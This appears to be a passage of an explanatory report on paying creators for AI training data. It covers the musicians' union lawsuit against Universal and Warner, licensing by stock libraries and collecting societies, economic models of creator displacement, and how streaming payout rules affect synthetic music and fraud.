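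Universal and Sony dispute this account. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports their allegation that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music. A company could do this without copying a label's files again, for instance by training a new model on an old model's output. Whether Suno did this or something like it is for the court to decide.

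Brody also says that the partnerships are meant to create new products with the music industry, not to acquire training data. If Suno pays mainly for the right to offer remixes of famous songs, a label could credit most of the money to the stars whose songs fans choose. A session guitarist who played on less famous recordings used to train the model would have a weaker claim to it.

Warner promised that its Suno deal would give artists and songwriters control over the use of their "names, images, likenesses, voices, and compositions" in new AI music, according to Mixmag's *Warner Music asks court to throw out musicians' union lawsuit*. The list leaves out recordings, so an artist could stop Suno from imitating her voice and still have her albums in its training data.

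Complete Music Update's *US musicians' union sues Universal and Warner over AI deals* (2026) reports that the major labels apparently plan to ask artists before allowing voice clones and songwriters before allowing remixes, but to include whole catalogs in training without asking either group. Artists would then have bargaining power over the uses that depend on their fame but very little over training, where consent would have mattered most to less famous artists.

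Record labels could disclose more about their AI licensing deals and still make them. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some nonfiction authors $2,500 for each older book it licensed for three years of AI training, and it would keep an equal amount. Authors could refuse, and they knew what the publisher would earn.

### The musicians' union and the "new use" clause

Session musicians usually work for a fixed fee and do not own the copyright in the recordings they play on. They depend on the Sound Recording Labor Agreement, a contract between the labels and the American Federation of Musicians (AFM). In its June 2026 suit, the union accuses Universal and Warner of breaking the agreement.

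The dispute is about Article 21(a), which covers "new use". When a label uses a recording for a purpose the agreement does not cover, it must pay the musicians what they would have earned if they had made the recording for that purpose under the relevant union contract. For example, if a song recorded for an album is used in a film, the musicians should get what the union's film contract would have paid them. The label must also tell the union which recordings it has licensed, to whom and for what. The clause applies to recordings made since January 1954.

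Nobody disputes that the agreement does not mention AI training. In its *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand*, the American Federation of Musicians concludes that training is therefore a new use, and says it believes the Suno and Udio deals include thousands of recordings covered by the agreement. It alleges that the labels received money for past infringement and will receive more as the AI companies continue to use the recordings. The union has not seen the contracts, so it bases these allegations on press releases and news reports.

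The labels argue the opposite. Universal calls the clause "a rate-conversion provision, not an open-ended royalty provision", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner* (2026). Films are covered by a union contract with pay rates that a label can look up, but AI training is not. In a letter to the court, Warner Music Group (2026) argued that musicians who own no copyright can claim only what a contract gives them, and that the union is asking a judge to write terms it should win in negotiations.

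Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss* (2026) sets out several replies from the union. The union says that the clause is at least ambiguous, which should be enough to keep the court from dismissing the case. It also says that the court could apply the agreement's pay rate for sampling, which covers copying part of a recording into a computer for use in another song. The comparison with sampling looks strained for training, because a trained model does not normally insert pieces of a recording into its output. It fits Udio's planned remix app better, since each remix starts from a specific recording.

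The union's most persuasive argument is that labels must notify it of licenses. Warner says that a label must report a license only when another union contract sets a payment for it. On that reading, a label could decide privately that it owed nothing and then withhold the information the union would need to challenge the decision. Even if the union won only this point, it would learn which recordings the labels had licensed.

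Judge Edgardo Ramos seemed sympathetic to the musicians at a hearing in July. He asked why the labels, which were presumably benefiting from the licenses, shouldn't pay the people who made the music. But he could agree that musicians deserve a share and still dismiss the case, because fairness alone does not create a contractual right.

According to Houghton's *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (2026), the labels' motions to dismiss were before the judge by mid-September. If the judge lets the case proceed, the union could demand the AI contracts as evidence. Houghton writes that the labels keep all the proceeds of these deals but cites no document, and Universal says its deals compensate artists and songwriters. Both could be partly right if the labels pay featured artists, whose names appear on the records, but not session players.

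The case also affects contract talks. The old agreement expired in January 2026, but the parties extended its rates to July 31, according to the Toronto Musicians' Association's *Sound Recording Labor Agreement*. Warner's lawyer told Ramos that negotiations had ended an earlier dispute over video games. Under the resulting rule, the label now pays musicians a percentage of its licensing revenue from games. Negotiations could produce a similar rule for AI, and a label that fears having to reveal its contracts in court has more reason to offer a good percentage.

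Singers have negotiated some protection through their union, SAG-AFTRA. Under its contract, labels that release a track with a purely synthetic voice must pay streaming royalties into a fund for performers, as though a person had sung it, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin* (2025). If a label releases a digital copy of a session singer's voice, it owes at least three times the basic fee for recording one track. It also needs the singer's written consent, separately from the main contract, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Contract with Groundbreaking A.I. Protections and 26.3% Compounded Wage Increase Approved*. These rules govern tracks that labels release or license, and do not clearly give a backing singer anything when an outside company trains on her old recordings.

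### Payments to photographers

Photographers who sell through a stock library are better placed to receive licensing money than those whose pictures AI companies copy from the open web, because they already have a contract with the library and an account it pays into. Libraries have licensed pictures to AI companies along with their keywords and descriptions. Wolff considers this text a large part of the pictures' value, because a model needs accurate text to connect words with images. Contributors write many of the descriptions themselves.

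Shutterstock shares money from these deals through its Contributor Fund, which generally pays every six months. A contributor's share depends on how much of the licensed material is theirs. Contributors are included in future training deals unless they opt out. Adobe pays a bonus to contributors whose images helped train Firefly, its image generator. The bonus depends on how many approved images a contributor has and how many times those images were licensed in a given year. Adobe does not let contributors opt their stock images out of Firefly's training.

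Neither Shutterstock nor Adobe publishes a typical payment. Contributors who compared their first payments from the Shutterstock fund generally reported less than one cent per image, so someone with 3,000 pictures would have received under $30. At the stock library Goldberg and Lam studied, a photographer earns about a dollar from one ordinary license, as much as the fund would pay for more than 100 images at that rate. Adobe's bonus is harder to express per image, because a small portfolio that sells well can earn more than a large one that does not.

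Payments to individual contributors are small because the catalogs are enormous. If a library earned $100 million a year from AI companies and paid contributors 20% of that, split equally across 800 million items, each item would earn 2.5 cents. A contributor with 3,000 pictures would get $75 a year. Doubling the contributors' share to 40% would raise that to $150, still far from a living.

Getty Images built an image generator with the chipmaker Nvidia and trained it only on pictures from its library. Contributors get a recurring share of the generator's revenue, based partly on how many of their files it was trained on and partly on their ordinary sales. Unlike a one-time training fee, these payments can grow if the generator succeeds, but they can also be less than what contributors lose when customers generate pictures instead of licensing them.

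### Collective licenses for songwriters

A songwriter cannot easily negotiate with every AI company, but a collecting society can negotiate for many songwriters at once. It already has the lists of songs, writers and publishers that it needs to divide the fees.

Sweden's STIM introduced a license for AI training in September 2025. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm startup that lets people make AI versions of songs. AI companies pay an upfront fee and a share of their revenue. They must also use an attribution service, but STIM could divide its share of revenue by a simpler rule if the service's estimates prove too rough.

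In 2024, GEMA proposed a larger charge of 30% of an AI provider's net revenue, plus a further payment when people use the generated music, such as when it plays on the radio or a streaming service. If a song generator earned €10 million in net revenue, GEMA's members and other rightsholders under the license would receive €3 million, minus administrative costs and plus any later payments. Neither Suno nor OpenAI has agreed to these terms, but GEMA's two later court wins in Munich give both companies a reason to negotiate.

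Collecting societies usually pay writers and publishers separately, so a publisher that is still recovering an advance cannot simply keep the writer's share, as a record label often can with an artist's share when it receives the money first. These licenses cover compositions, so a drummer who did not help write the song gets nothing from them, no matter how much the model learned from the drumming.

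### Payment required by law

In March 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for developers to disclose what they used to train AI models and for creators to be paid fairly for that use, including past use. It opposed a general license that would let developers train on anything for a flat fee, and preferred that owners be able to refuse. The resolution is not binding, and a new EU law would have to begin with a proposal from the European Commission.

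In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed nearly the opposite approach, a mandatory blanket license that would let developers train on any work they had obtained lawfully, without owners being able to object. Once a company earned money from its model, it would owe a percentage of its global revenue, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. A central nonprofit would collect the money and distribute it through organizations representing different kinds of creators. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, disagreed and wanted an exception allowing training without payment. India would have to amend its copyright law to adopt the license.

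A blanket license would most help creators who already have little power to refuse. A session musician whose consent nobody asks for now would lose no real bargaining power and might gain a payment. A famous singer could be worse off because she could no longer demand a high price or withhold her music.

Any such system also needs a rule for dividing the money, and US law sets one for digital radio. When internet and satellite radio services pay for recordings under their compulsory license, half the money goes to the copyright owner and 45% to the featured artist. A fund for session musicians and a fund for backing singers each get 2.5%. Because the law fixes the shares, a label cannot bargain them down in an artist's contract.

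### From the AI company to the guitarist

Suppose that an AI company pays $10 for the right to train on one recording, song or photograph. The recording has a featured artist who earns a 25% royalty and five session musicians, and collecting bodies keep 10% for their costs. One songwriter and one publisher split the song's payment equally. The stock library passes on 20% to the photographer. All the percentages in the table are assumed except the digital radio shares, which are real.

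| Route | Who is paid first | Artist, writer or photographer | Each session musician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label deal, on the labels' reading of the union contract | Label | $2.50 to the featured artist | $0 |
| Label deal, if the union won 5% of the fee | Label | $2.50 to the featured artist | 10 cents |
| Collective license for songs | Collecting society | $4.50 to the songwriter | $0 |
| Compulsory license for recordings, divided as in digital radio | Collecting body | $4.05 to the featured artist | 4.5 cents |
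| Stock library fund | Library | $2 to the photographer | Does not apply |

The featured artist may never receive the $2.50. If the label is still recovering an advance, it can put the money toward that debt, and if the artist's contract excludes deals for the whole catalog, the label may owe the artist nothing. The photographer is more likely to be paid, but $2 is unrealistically high, since training deals have usually earned contributors cents per picture.

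The guitarist earns little per recording on every route, but the total depends on the number of recordings. With a one-time fee, a guitarist who played on 2,000 recordings would receive $200 if the union won its 5%, and $90 under the digital radio rule. If the AI company paid the same $10 every year, the totals after ten years would be $2,000 and $900.

Money from a lawsuit generally goes to the copyright owners, and their contracts determine what they owe artists. This would apply to any damages Universal and Sony win from Suno. Warner argues that the union agreement doesn't entitle session musicians to any share of a settlement. A large verdict could therefore improve the bargaining position of all copyright owners without paying the people who played on the recordings.

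### What the companies could disclose

Universal and Warner could answer most of this question from their own accounts. They would need to list the recordings licensed to each AI company, the total paid, and the percentages that went to featured artists, songwriters and session musicians. They would also need to separate payments for past infringement from fees for future use, since a label might share one and keep the other. If a label received shares in an AI company instead of cash, it would need to say whether artists will get part of the profit when it sells those shares.

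Labels could easily provide some of this. The union agreement already has a form for new uses that covers the recording, the artists, the date, the intended use and the licensee. Labels could complete it for AI deals without admitting that they owe a particular rate.

An independent auditor could choose 1,000 recordings at random and check the royalty statements of everyone who performed on them. Some artists might be credited with AI income that only reduced what they owed on an old advance, so the auditor would have to record money paid out separately from money credited. For session players, the auditor could use the union's records of who played on each recording in place of royalty statements.

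AI companies also hold information that musicians need, namely which works they used for training. Universal and Sony could identify the 60,202 recordings in their second case only after a lawsuit gave them access to Suno's data. Individual musicians have had to rely on tools such as journalist Alex Reisner's, which lets them search some known training datasets for their work, NPR reports. A public list of training works would show musicians whether they have anything to claim, and the labels' payment records would show who received the money.

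Stock libraries could publish the total paid into their funds each year and the median payment per contributor. The median matters more than the average because a few agencies with millions of pictures can raise the average while most photographers receive a few dollars.

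## Does paying for training data protect creators' sales?

Paying creators for training data can raise their income, but it doesn't protect their sales and may reduce them. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a company that sells both creators' work and its own AI's output. If the company pays nothing for training data, it has to leave creators enough sales to stop them from quitting and withdrawing their data. Paying lets it keep the data while taking those sales. Most real creators probably can't protect their sales by threatening to withdraw their data, because companies can replace any one person's data or have already copied it.

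### A company that needs the creators it competes with

Picture a stock library that sells the work of two photographers, one better than the other, and trains an image generator on their pictures. Buyers have different tastes. The model spreads them evenly along a line, with the weaker photographer's style at one end and the better photographer's at the other. For each buyer,

gain from a photograph = quality − price − distance from the photographer's style

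The library charges one price for all photographs, as stock libraries usually do, and another for AI images. A generator trained on both photographers' pictures can match any buyer's taste, so buyers lose nothing to distance. Its quality is

AI quality = quality before training + ½ × better photographer's quality + ½ × weaker photographer's quality

When a photographer quits, she withdraws her pictures from the training data. AI quality falls, and buyers whose taste is far from the remaining photographer's style must work harder to get the image they want.

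Let α be the photographers' share of revenue, P the price of a photograph and P_AI the price of an AI image. Without payment for data, photographers must accept training as a condition of selling through the library, and

photographer's income = α × her sales × P

library's profit = (1 − α) × all photograph sales × P + AI sales × P_AI

With payment, a photographer can refuse training and still sell her pictures. The library gives the share α of its AI revenue to those who agree, in equal parts, a rule Luo and colleagues based on Shutterstock's Contributor Fund. If both agree,

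photographer's income = α × (her sales × P + ½ × AI sales × P_AI)

library's profit = (1 − α) × (all photograph sales × P + AI sales × P_AI)

Each photographer also has a cost of staying, which is higher for the better one. The library sets its prices, the photographers decide whether to stay and whether to allow training, and then the buyers choose.

### The weaker photographer earns more by selling nothing

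The case below uses values from Luo and colleagues' illustrations, scaled to euros and 1,000 buyers. The better photographer's pictures are worth €7 in quality and the weaker one's €4. A buyer at the opposite end of the line from a photographer loses €10 to distance. The generator is worth nothing before training, so its quality afterward is €5.50, the average of the two photographers'. Photographers get 30% of revenue. Staying costs the weaker photographer €52 and the better one €90.

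| For 1,000 buyers | No AI images | AI images, no payment for data | AI images, payment for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a photograph | €2.75 | €3.51 | €6.25 |
| Price of an AI image | – | €5.50 | €5.50 |
| Weaker photographer's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Better photographer's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI sales | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker photographer's income after costs | €52 | €0 | €712 |
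| Better photographer's income after costs | €260 | €277 | €814 |
| Library's profit | €1,059 | €4,289 | €3,889 |
| Buyers' surplus | €981 | €621 | €28 |
| Total surplus | €2,352 | €5,187 | €5,443 |

Buyers' surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay. Total surplus is buyers' surplus plus the library's profit and the photographers' income after costs.

Without payment for training data, the weaker photographer sells 49 pictures at €3.51 each and keeps 30%, which just covers her €52 cost. The library would rather sell AI images to those 49 buyers, since it keeps all €5.50 of an AI sale and only €2.46 of a photograph sale. But if it raised the price of photographs any further, she would earn less than €52 and quit, and the library's profit would fall from €4,289 to at most €858. A generator trained only on the better photographer's pictures would compete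 with that photographer for the same buyers. If it won them, the better photographer would quit too, and the library would have nothing to train on.

If photographers are paid for training data, the library can raise the price of photographs to €6.25, more than any buyer would pay for the weaker photographer's work. She sells nothing, but AI images bring in about €5,088, and her half of the photographers' 30% share is €763, so she stays and keeps supplying data. The price and quality of AI images are the same with or without payment, so her sales fall only because the library no longer needs to preserve them to keep her supplying data.

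Paying for training data leaves the two photographers €1,248 better off in total. Buyers lose €593, because photographs cost more and the library charges AI buyers the most they would pay. The library loses €400, so here it would pay for data only if a law required it. Total surplus still rises by €255, because more buyers get an image that matches their taste.

The library would sometimes choose to pay for training data. When staying costs photographers more, a library that doesn't pay for data has to lower the price of photographs so that the weaker photographer sells enough to stay. If both photographers' costs were about 64% higher, paying and not paying would be equally profitable, and above that the library would prefer to pay.

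A better generator widens the gap between photographers' income and sales. Suppose its images are worth €1.50 before training, and training brings them up to the better photographer's €7 quality. Without payment for training data, the photographers would still sell 49 and 349 pictures. With payment, each would receive €1,050 for her data but sell no pictures, because AI images would take the whole market.

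These payments are far larger than those in real training deals, which have usually earned contributors a few cents per picture or less. Payments that small would hardly make up for a photographer's lost sales.

### Harder prompting and unequal shares

The example so far assumes that buyers can get the right AI image without effort. Luo and colleagues also consider generators that are harder to control. If buyers would pay €3 to avoid the effort of prompting, the library has to cut the price of an AI image to €2.50. With payment for training data, the weaker photographer still sells nothing, and her income after costs falls from €712 to €239.

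If buyers value the effort of prompting at €4, she sells 50 pictures with payment and 49 without it. The library then earns so little from AI images that it prefers to sell her photographs as well. In this example, her sales recover once buyers value that effort at more than about €3.62. Payment for data is therefore most likely to reduce creators' sales where buyers can easily get what they want from a prompt, such as a generic background image.

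The library could also divide the AI money according to how much each photographer's pictures improve the generator. In the example, the weaker photographer would receive €555 instead of €763, and the better one would gain the difference. Prices, sales and the library's profit would stay the same, so a fairer division would not bring back any sales.

How the payment is divided matters more if the weaker photographer's pictures are also less useful for training. If they improved the generator only about a tenth as much as the main case assumes, payment by contribution, such as Shapley shares, would no longer cover her costs, while equal shares would still give her more than €400. Payment by contribution would also need better attribution than current methods provide.

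### When the company can do without a creator's data

The weaker photographer keeps her sales even without payment for training data, because her leaving would ruin the library's AI business. This result depends on three assumptions, each of which is doubtful for most creators.

The model has only two photographers, but real stock libraries have thousands. If 10,000 photographers contributed equally to the €5.50 of AI quality, one departure would make each AI image worth about a twentieth of a cent less. Across 602 AI sales, the library would lose about 33 cents, which is too little to make it hold down the price of photographs. If a tenth of the photographers left together, each AI image would be worth 55 cents less, and the library would lose about €330.

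The model also assumes that photographers who leave take their data with them. That assumption fits a license that must be renewed, or a generator that needs a steady supply of new pictures. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a library with permanent rights to old pictures would have less reason to preserve photographers' sales. A photographer who quits such a library can withhold only her future work.

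The library cannot earn anything from its generator without the photographers' pictures. If it could license a good generator trained elsewhere, it could lose both photographers and still sell AI images.

Where these assumptions fail, the library can reduce creators' sales whether or not they are paid for their data, and payment gives them some income they would not otherwise have had. The model then overestimates how much payment reduces their sales, but payment still doesn't protect those sales.

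Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Generative AI and Copyright*, study how the supply of old data changes the effect of a training fee. In their model, creators work by hand, use an AI tool or produce nothing, and an AI developer buys human-made work to improve the tool. The developer chooses at random among old and new works. Suppose it needs 100,000 works and pays €10 for each. If only 100,000 exist, a new work is certain to earn the fee. If 100 million exist, a new work has a one in a thousand chance, so the fee raises the creator's expected income from that work by one cent.

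A fee that adds so little doesn't change what people choose to make. Yang and Zhang find that when old data is plentiful, creators' total income is highest if developers pay nothing, because free data makes the AI tool better. But this total includes people who create with AI, so photographers who work without it may not gain.

### What creators did when their work became training data

Creators withhold work when a platform opens it to AI training, but the effect on the platform may be small. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) studies Unsplash, which offers about 6 million photos and illustrations, nearly all free to use. In August 2020, the company released keywords and other data for 25,000 featured nature photos and explicitly allowed commercial AI training. Its database query selected the photos in no deliberate order, so the researchers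 could reasonably compare contributors with photos in the release to those without.

Unsplash contributors with a photo in the release were more likely to leave the platform. Those who stayed uploaded about 40% fewer new photos a month. Professionals and successful photographers cut back the most, and people with several photos in the release cut back almost twice as much as people with one. The response grew stronger after capable image generators became widely known. Activity on Instagram did not change, so these photographers were still taking and sharing pictures, but fewer on Unsplash.

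Peukert and colleagues estimate that releasing the whole catalog would have halved the flow of new photos. The actual release affected only about 5% of contributors and, according to a later version of the study, reduced the total flow by about 2%. Unsplash contributors also gave up little by leaving, since most earned nothing directly from the site. A photographer who relies on monthly royalties from a stock library would lose income if she carried out the same threat to leave.

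Artists on DeviantArt had more to lose, because they can sell downloads, commissions and subscriptions there. Lin found that uploads by non-AI artists on the site fell 21% after the launch of a generator that trained on members' art by default. DeviantArt reversed that default after two days, so the protest won a concession on consent. Many artists remained suspicious, and some sued the site and two AI companies in January 2023.

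The artists Lin could also follow on Instagram posted fewer pictures on DeviantArt after the generator arrived, but they did not post less on Instagram. They also did not keep their best work off DeviantArt. Works they posted on both sites drew more likes and comments on Instagram than works they posted only there, and that gap did not change.

AI users filled part of the gap. About 11% of the artists in Lin's sample used AI, and the established artists among them published 55% to 60% more. If 100 digital artists had published equally before, and 11 then published 55% more while the other 89 published 21% less, total uploads would fall by about 13%, and uploads of human-made work would fall by more. Withdrawal therefore hurts a platform less if it mainly needs a full catalog than if it needs human work to train on.

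Artists' fear that their work will be used to train AI may not explain the whole drop in uploads on DeviantArt. Competition from AI images can also discourage uploads, as Kim and colleagues found on Pixiv. The Unsplash study separates the two causes better because all its contributors faced the same image generators, but only some had photos in the released dataset.

Huang, Fu and Ghose, whose work Lin cites, found that artists on LOFTER, another art site, published 40% to 50% less after it introduced an image generator, and that their output did not return to its earlier level after the site removed the tool. A platform that expects such a response has a reason to ask artists for consent first. None of these studies measured whether artists' withdrawal led a platform to protect anyone's sales.

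### Selling through an intermediary

The photographers in Luo and colleagues' model deal directly with the library, but many creators depend on a label, publisher or data company to sell for them. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2025) compares three arrangements for a platform that needs several kinds of content and doesn't know what the work costs each creator. The platform can buy directly from creators, buy from a union that represents all of them, or contract with a broker who then has to find the content.

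The platform does worst under the broker arrangement. Suppose a platform needs 100 recordings to train an AI, and either jazz or folk would do. Each musician's cost per recording is between €5 and €10, and only the musician knows it. If the jazz musician's cost is €6 and the folk musician's is €8, a platform that buys directly can take bids and get the jazz recordings for €8 each, or €800 in total.

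Now suppose the platform has already signed a contract with a broker for 100 jazz recordings. The jazz musician knows the broker must deliver and can hold out for €10 each, so the platform has to pay the broker €1,000. If jazz had turned out to cost €9 and folk €6, the contract would still have required jazz, wasting €300 of effort.

In the full model, the broker passes on everything it receives. Ai and colleagues call the outcome "lose-lose" because social welfare and the platform's revenue both fall. Creators as a group receive at least as much money as when a profit-seeking platform buys from them directly, although they may also put in more effort. A union also weakens the platform's power over prices, but it can do so without forcing the platform to commit to the wrong kind of work.

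Musicians would gain from a broker's contract only if they could still refuse it. Session musicians cannot refuse when a label licenses old recordings it already owns, and a label usually keeps a featured artist's recordings when she leaves. The broker result therefore applies better to companies that commission new work for AI training than to labels.

Ai and colleagues also find that a platform will always buy some human work of every kind, because that work improves the AI, though the amount may be small. In one simulation, the platform bought about ten units of one kind of content even when its audience wanted much less, because the content helped the AI produce another kind. Those creators would mainly be supplying data, like Luo and colleagues' weaker photographer.

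### Paying for new work

Paying for training data has more effect on what people create when AI developers need new human work. When Yang and Zhang assume that developers have used up the old data, a moderate training fee can bring in more human work and improve the AI model. If the fee is too high, developers stop buying, so creators earn nothing from training and make what they would have made without a fee. Luo and colleagues leave open whether payments for data would keep people producing new work after their sales disappear.

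Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, describes a platform that sells no AI content of its own and gains by paying for human work, even though it cannot tell which works are AI-generated. Its users can make something in their own style, at a cost, or generate something for free with little control over the result. The generator produces too many works in some styles and too few in others, and audiences engage less when they can't find what they like.

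In this model, a work earns more when its style has a large audience and few competing works:

earnings per work ∝ (style's share of the audience ÷ style's share of works)^a

Here a is a number between 0 and 1. If a is ½, a work in a style with 2% of the audience earns twice as much as it would if supply matched demand when the style has 0.5% of the works, and half as much when it has 8%. The platform can make it worthwhile for more people to create by hand by adding a payment that depends on the style and how crowded it is. Chaimanowong finds that a well-designed payment increases both the supply of valuable human work and the platform's profit.

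In Chaimanowong's model, the platform profits because human work fills gaps that the generator leaves. In Luo and colleagues' model, the generator can match every taste, so the library profits by replacing photographs. Chaimanowong's result also depends on people having little control over what they generate. If they could direct the generator to whichever style paid best, they could fill that style with free AI works and collect the payments meant for people who work by hand.

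## Would different payout rules protect human creators?

Different payout rules could partly protect human creators. If a streaming service divided each subscriber's fee only among the tracks that subscriber played, none of it would go to synthetic music they never play, and running bots on paid accounts would lose money. However, some human musicians would lose income to others. Paying less for synthetic work would do more for human creators as a group, but it depends on AI detectors. Even a 1% error rate could cost wrongly flagged musicians more in total than all human musicians now lose to AI tracks. No payout rule does much for a musician whose own listeners switch to synthetic music.

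### Dividing each subscriber's fee separately

Suppose two subscribers each put €7 into the pool. One plays a jazz trio 10 times in a month, and the other plays synthetic sleep music 990 times. Under a pro-rata payout, the trio has 1% of the plays and gets 1% of the €14 pool, or €0.14. Under a user-centric payout, the service divides each subscriber's €7 only among the works they played, so the trio gets €7.

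The result depends on who plays the synthetic music. If the jazz fan also left synthetic sleep music on at night, and it made up 990 of her 1,000 plays, the trio would get €0.07 of her €7 under user-centric payout. User-centric payout can also favor synthetic music. If the light listener played ten synthetic songs and the heavy listener played the trio 990 times, synthetic music would get €0.14 under pro-rata payout and €7 under user-centric payout.

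Under user-centric payout, synthetic music's share of the pool is its average share of each subscriber's plays, instead of its share of all plays. The two are equal if heavy and light listeners devote the same portion of their listening to synthetic music. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 57% of people have fully AI-made tracks in their playlists, according to Deezer's internal data, although 74% think they have none. If listening to AI tracks is spread that widely, a switch to user-centric payout might barely change what those tracks earn.

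### Which human musicians gain

A user-centric payout favors musicians whose fans play little else. Under it, a play is worth 3.5 cents if the subscriber plays 200 songs a month and 0.35 cents if she plays 2,000. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2023), in *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms*, review earlier work and also find, in theory, that artists with heavy listeners earn more under pro-rata. They describe an empirical study in which user-centric payout reduced superstars' advantage and favored music that people chose themselves over curated music. That might help ambient and jazz musicians who compete with cheap playlist music.

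*Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues, 2025) tested payout rules on the listening histories of about 583,000 people, with 27 billion plays of 439,000 artists. Under rules that divide each subscriber's fee separately, the artists who earned the most per play tended to have infrequent listeners, while those who earned the least tended to have devoted fans who listened a lot. Switching to such rules could therefore move income from a metal band whose fans play music all day to a singer whose fans listen on Sunday mornings, even if no AI tracks existed.

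Economists disagree about whether user-centric payout is an improvement. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero see "powerful arguments" for it and think pro-rata made sense only while services could not divide money by subscriber. Other theorists have found that pro-rata can be better for both artists and platforms, or fairer to listeners when musicians choose how much to invest in quality. Switching need not change the total paid to rightsholders. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says the company has no financial reason to prefer user-centric payout because it would still pay out 70% of its revenue (Schlinger 2026, *Deezer-CEO will bis Ende 2027 auf User Centric umstellen können*).

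### Bots on paid accounts

User-centric payout makes fraud like Michael Smith's, which used bots and AI songs, unprofitable. If an account costs €10 a month and the service passes on €7, a fraudster loses €3 per account however many songs the bot plays. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this holds for every rule that divides each subscriber's fee according to that subscriber's listening alone. User-centric payout also makes it unprofitable to bribe real people by paying their subscription fees in return for plays. It would not stop someone who hijacks existing accounts, because the owner pays the fee. If the owner plays 100 songs and the hijacker's bot adds 900, the hijacker gets €6.30 of the owner's €7.

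Under pro-rata, the same €10 account makes money once it plays more than about 1.43 times as many songs as the average subscriber without being caught. Yu (2026) argues in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* that pro-rata can survive if the service catches accounts above that level. Even if it doesn't, fraud has a limit because each fake play lowers the value of the next, but that limit is high. If ordinary subscribers played 30 songs a day and each bot played 636, as Smith's could, Yu's formula would allow up to 46 fake plays for every real one.

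Yu suggests paying part of the pool pro rata and the rest by user-centric payout. An even split would raise the break-even point only from 1.43 to 1.86 times the average. To make accounts like Smith's unprofitable, the pro-rata part could be no more than about 2% of the pool.

Ghosh and colleagues show that fraud protection has an unavoidable cost. If a rule keeps every artist's pay per play within a fixed range, an account with enough plays will earn more than its fee. Any rule that rules out such accounts must therefore allow very unequal pay per play. Their compromise takes a larger commission from light listeners:

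money passed on to artists = the smaller of (a fixed rate × subscriber's plays) and the whole fee

The service sets the rate so that artists as a group still get their usual share. In the jazz example, with a €10 fee and 70% for artists, the rate would be 40 cents. The trio would get €4, and the sleep music would get the heavy listener's entire €10. The trio does worse than under user-centric payout but far better than under pro-rata, and a bot account still can't earn back more than its fee.

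### Bonuses for established artists and stream minimums

In 2023 Deezer began working with Universal on an "artist-centric" payout, which pays a bonus to artists with an established audience and lower rates for noise tracks such as recordings of rain. Lanternier describes it as a step toward user-centric payout, taken because changing everything at once would have had large financial effects and made it hard to win over all rightsholders.

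The bonus protects established artists from synthetic music partly by taking money from less popular human musicians. Suppose that out of a billion plays, established artists get 800 million, less popular human musicians 150 million, and synthetic and noise tracks 50 million. If the service counts each play of an established artist twice, the established artists' share of a €1 million pool rises from €800,000 to about €889,000. The less popular musicians lose about €67,000, three times as much as the synthetic and noise tracks lose. An AI-generated band with enough listeners could also collect the bonus unless the service excluded it.

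Spotify's minimum of 1,000 streams per track per year also costs small acts money. A musician with twelve songs that each get 900 streams a year earns nothing from the recordings, while a musician with one song and the same 10,800 streams would earn roughly $32 to $54 at $3 to $5 per thousand streams. These losses are small, but they fall on beginners and niche musicians.

Yu finds that a minimum play count can also fail to deter fraud. A minimum below the number of plays cheaters already buy changes nothing. If it is slightly higher, they buy just enough extra fake plays to qualify, which dilutes the pool further and leaves everyone worse off, including the cheaters. Yu doesn't analyze much higher minimums, which would drive out more cheaters but also more human musicians.

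### A bonus for work the generator undersupplies

Chaimanowong proposes a bonus that would reward human work without requiring an AI detector. The platform would pay a fixed amount to every work whose ordinary earnings reach a threshold, whether a person or a generator made it. Works in styles the generator rarely produces earn more, so most of the bonus would go to styles in which people have a reason to create by hand.

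The main simulation has 26,500 consumers, 26,500 potential creators and a poorly trained generator. A work would earn 0.100 units if supply matched demand. Without a bonus, almost everyone uses the generator. When works that earn at least 0.110 get a bonus of 0.150, many people create by hand, and the platform's profit rises from 0.781 to 0.806. Lowering the threshold to 0.105 raises revenue, but the platform pays so much in bonuses that its profit falls to 0.789.

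A bonus helps more when each new generator learns from the works on the platform. Without one, the generator's output drifts over ten rounds toward a narrow style that few consumers want. The best bonus tested raised total profit over those rounds by about 8%.

A better generator can remove the platform's reason to pay a bonus. In a simpler example, Chaimanowong assumes that the generator undersupplies half of all styles. If it makes those styles at 20% or 30% of the rate audiences want, a bonus increases the platform's profit. At 40%, the platform profits most by paying no bonus and letting everyone use AI. The simulated platform keeps 90% of revenue, although Chaimanowong puts the usual commission at 30% to 45%.

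When paid, the bonus makes creating by hand at most as profitable as using AI, and only for some creators. People who work by hand in popular styles usually earn too little to qualify, though they gain if fewer generated works compete with theirs. A fixed bonus also gives cheaters a strong reason to buy just enough fake plays to reach the threshold, as in Yu's analysis of stream minimums.

### Charging for volume

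A platform could also charge for uploads. Zhang and Zhang treat AI works as a kind of pollution, because each one makes the catalog harder to search and its uploader doesn't bear that cost. They propose a charge equal to the annoyance that one more AI work causes:

charge per AI work = β × η ÷ (1 + η × volume of AI works)

Here β measures how much consumers mind the clutter, and η measures how quickly it builds up. With the baseline β of 2 and an η of 1, the charge is 1 when the volume of AI works is 1 and 0.5 when the volume is 3. The charge falls as AI works multiply because another irrelevant search result matters less when there are already thousands. It is meant to maximize total welfare, including buyers' benefit from cheap content, so it may do little for human creators' income.

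Zhang and Zhang's simulation of 50 human creators gives little reason for confidence either. They chose settings under which some human creators would survive, so the 18% survival rate is not a forecast. They write that a moderate cost per work prevented a collapse, but in the run they report, the number of human creators falls almost to zero before partly recovering.
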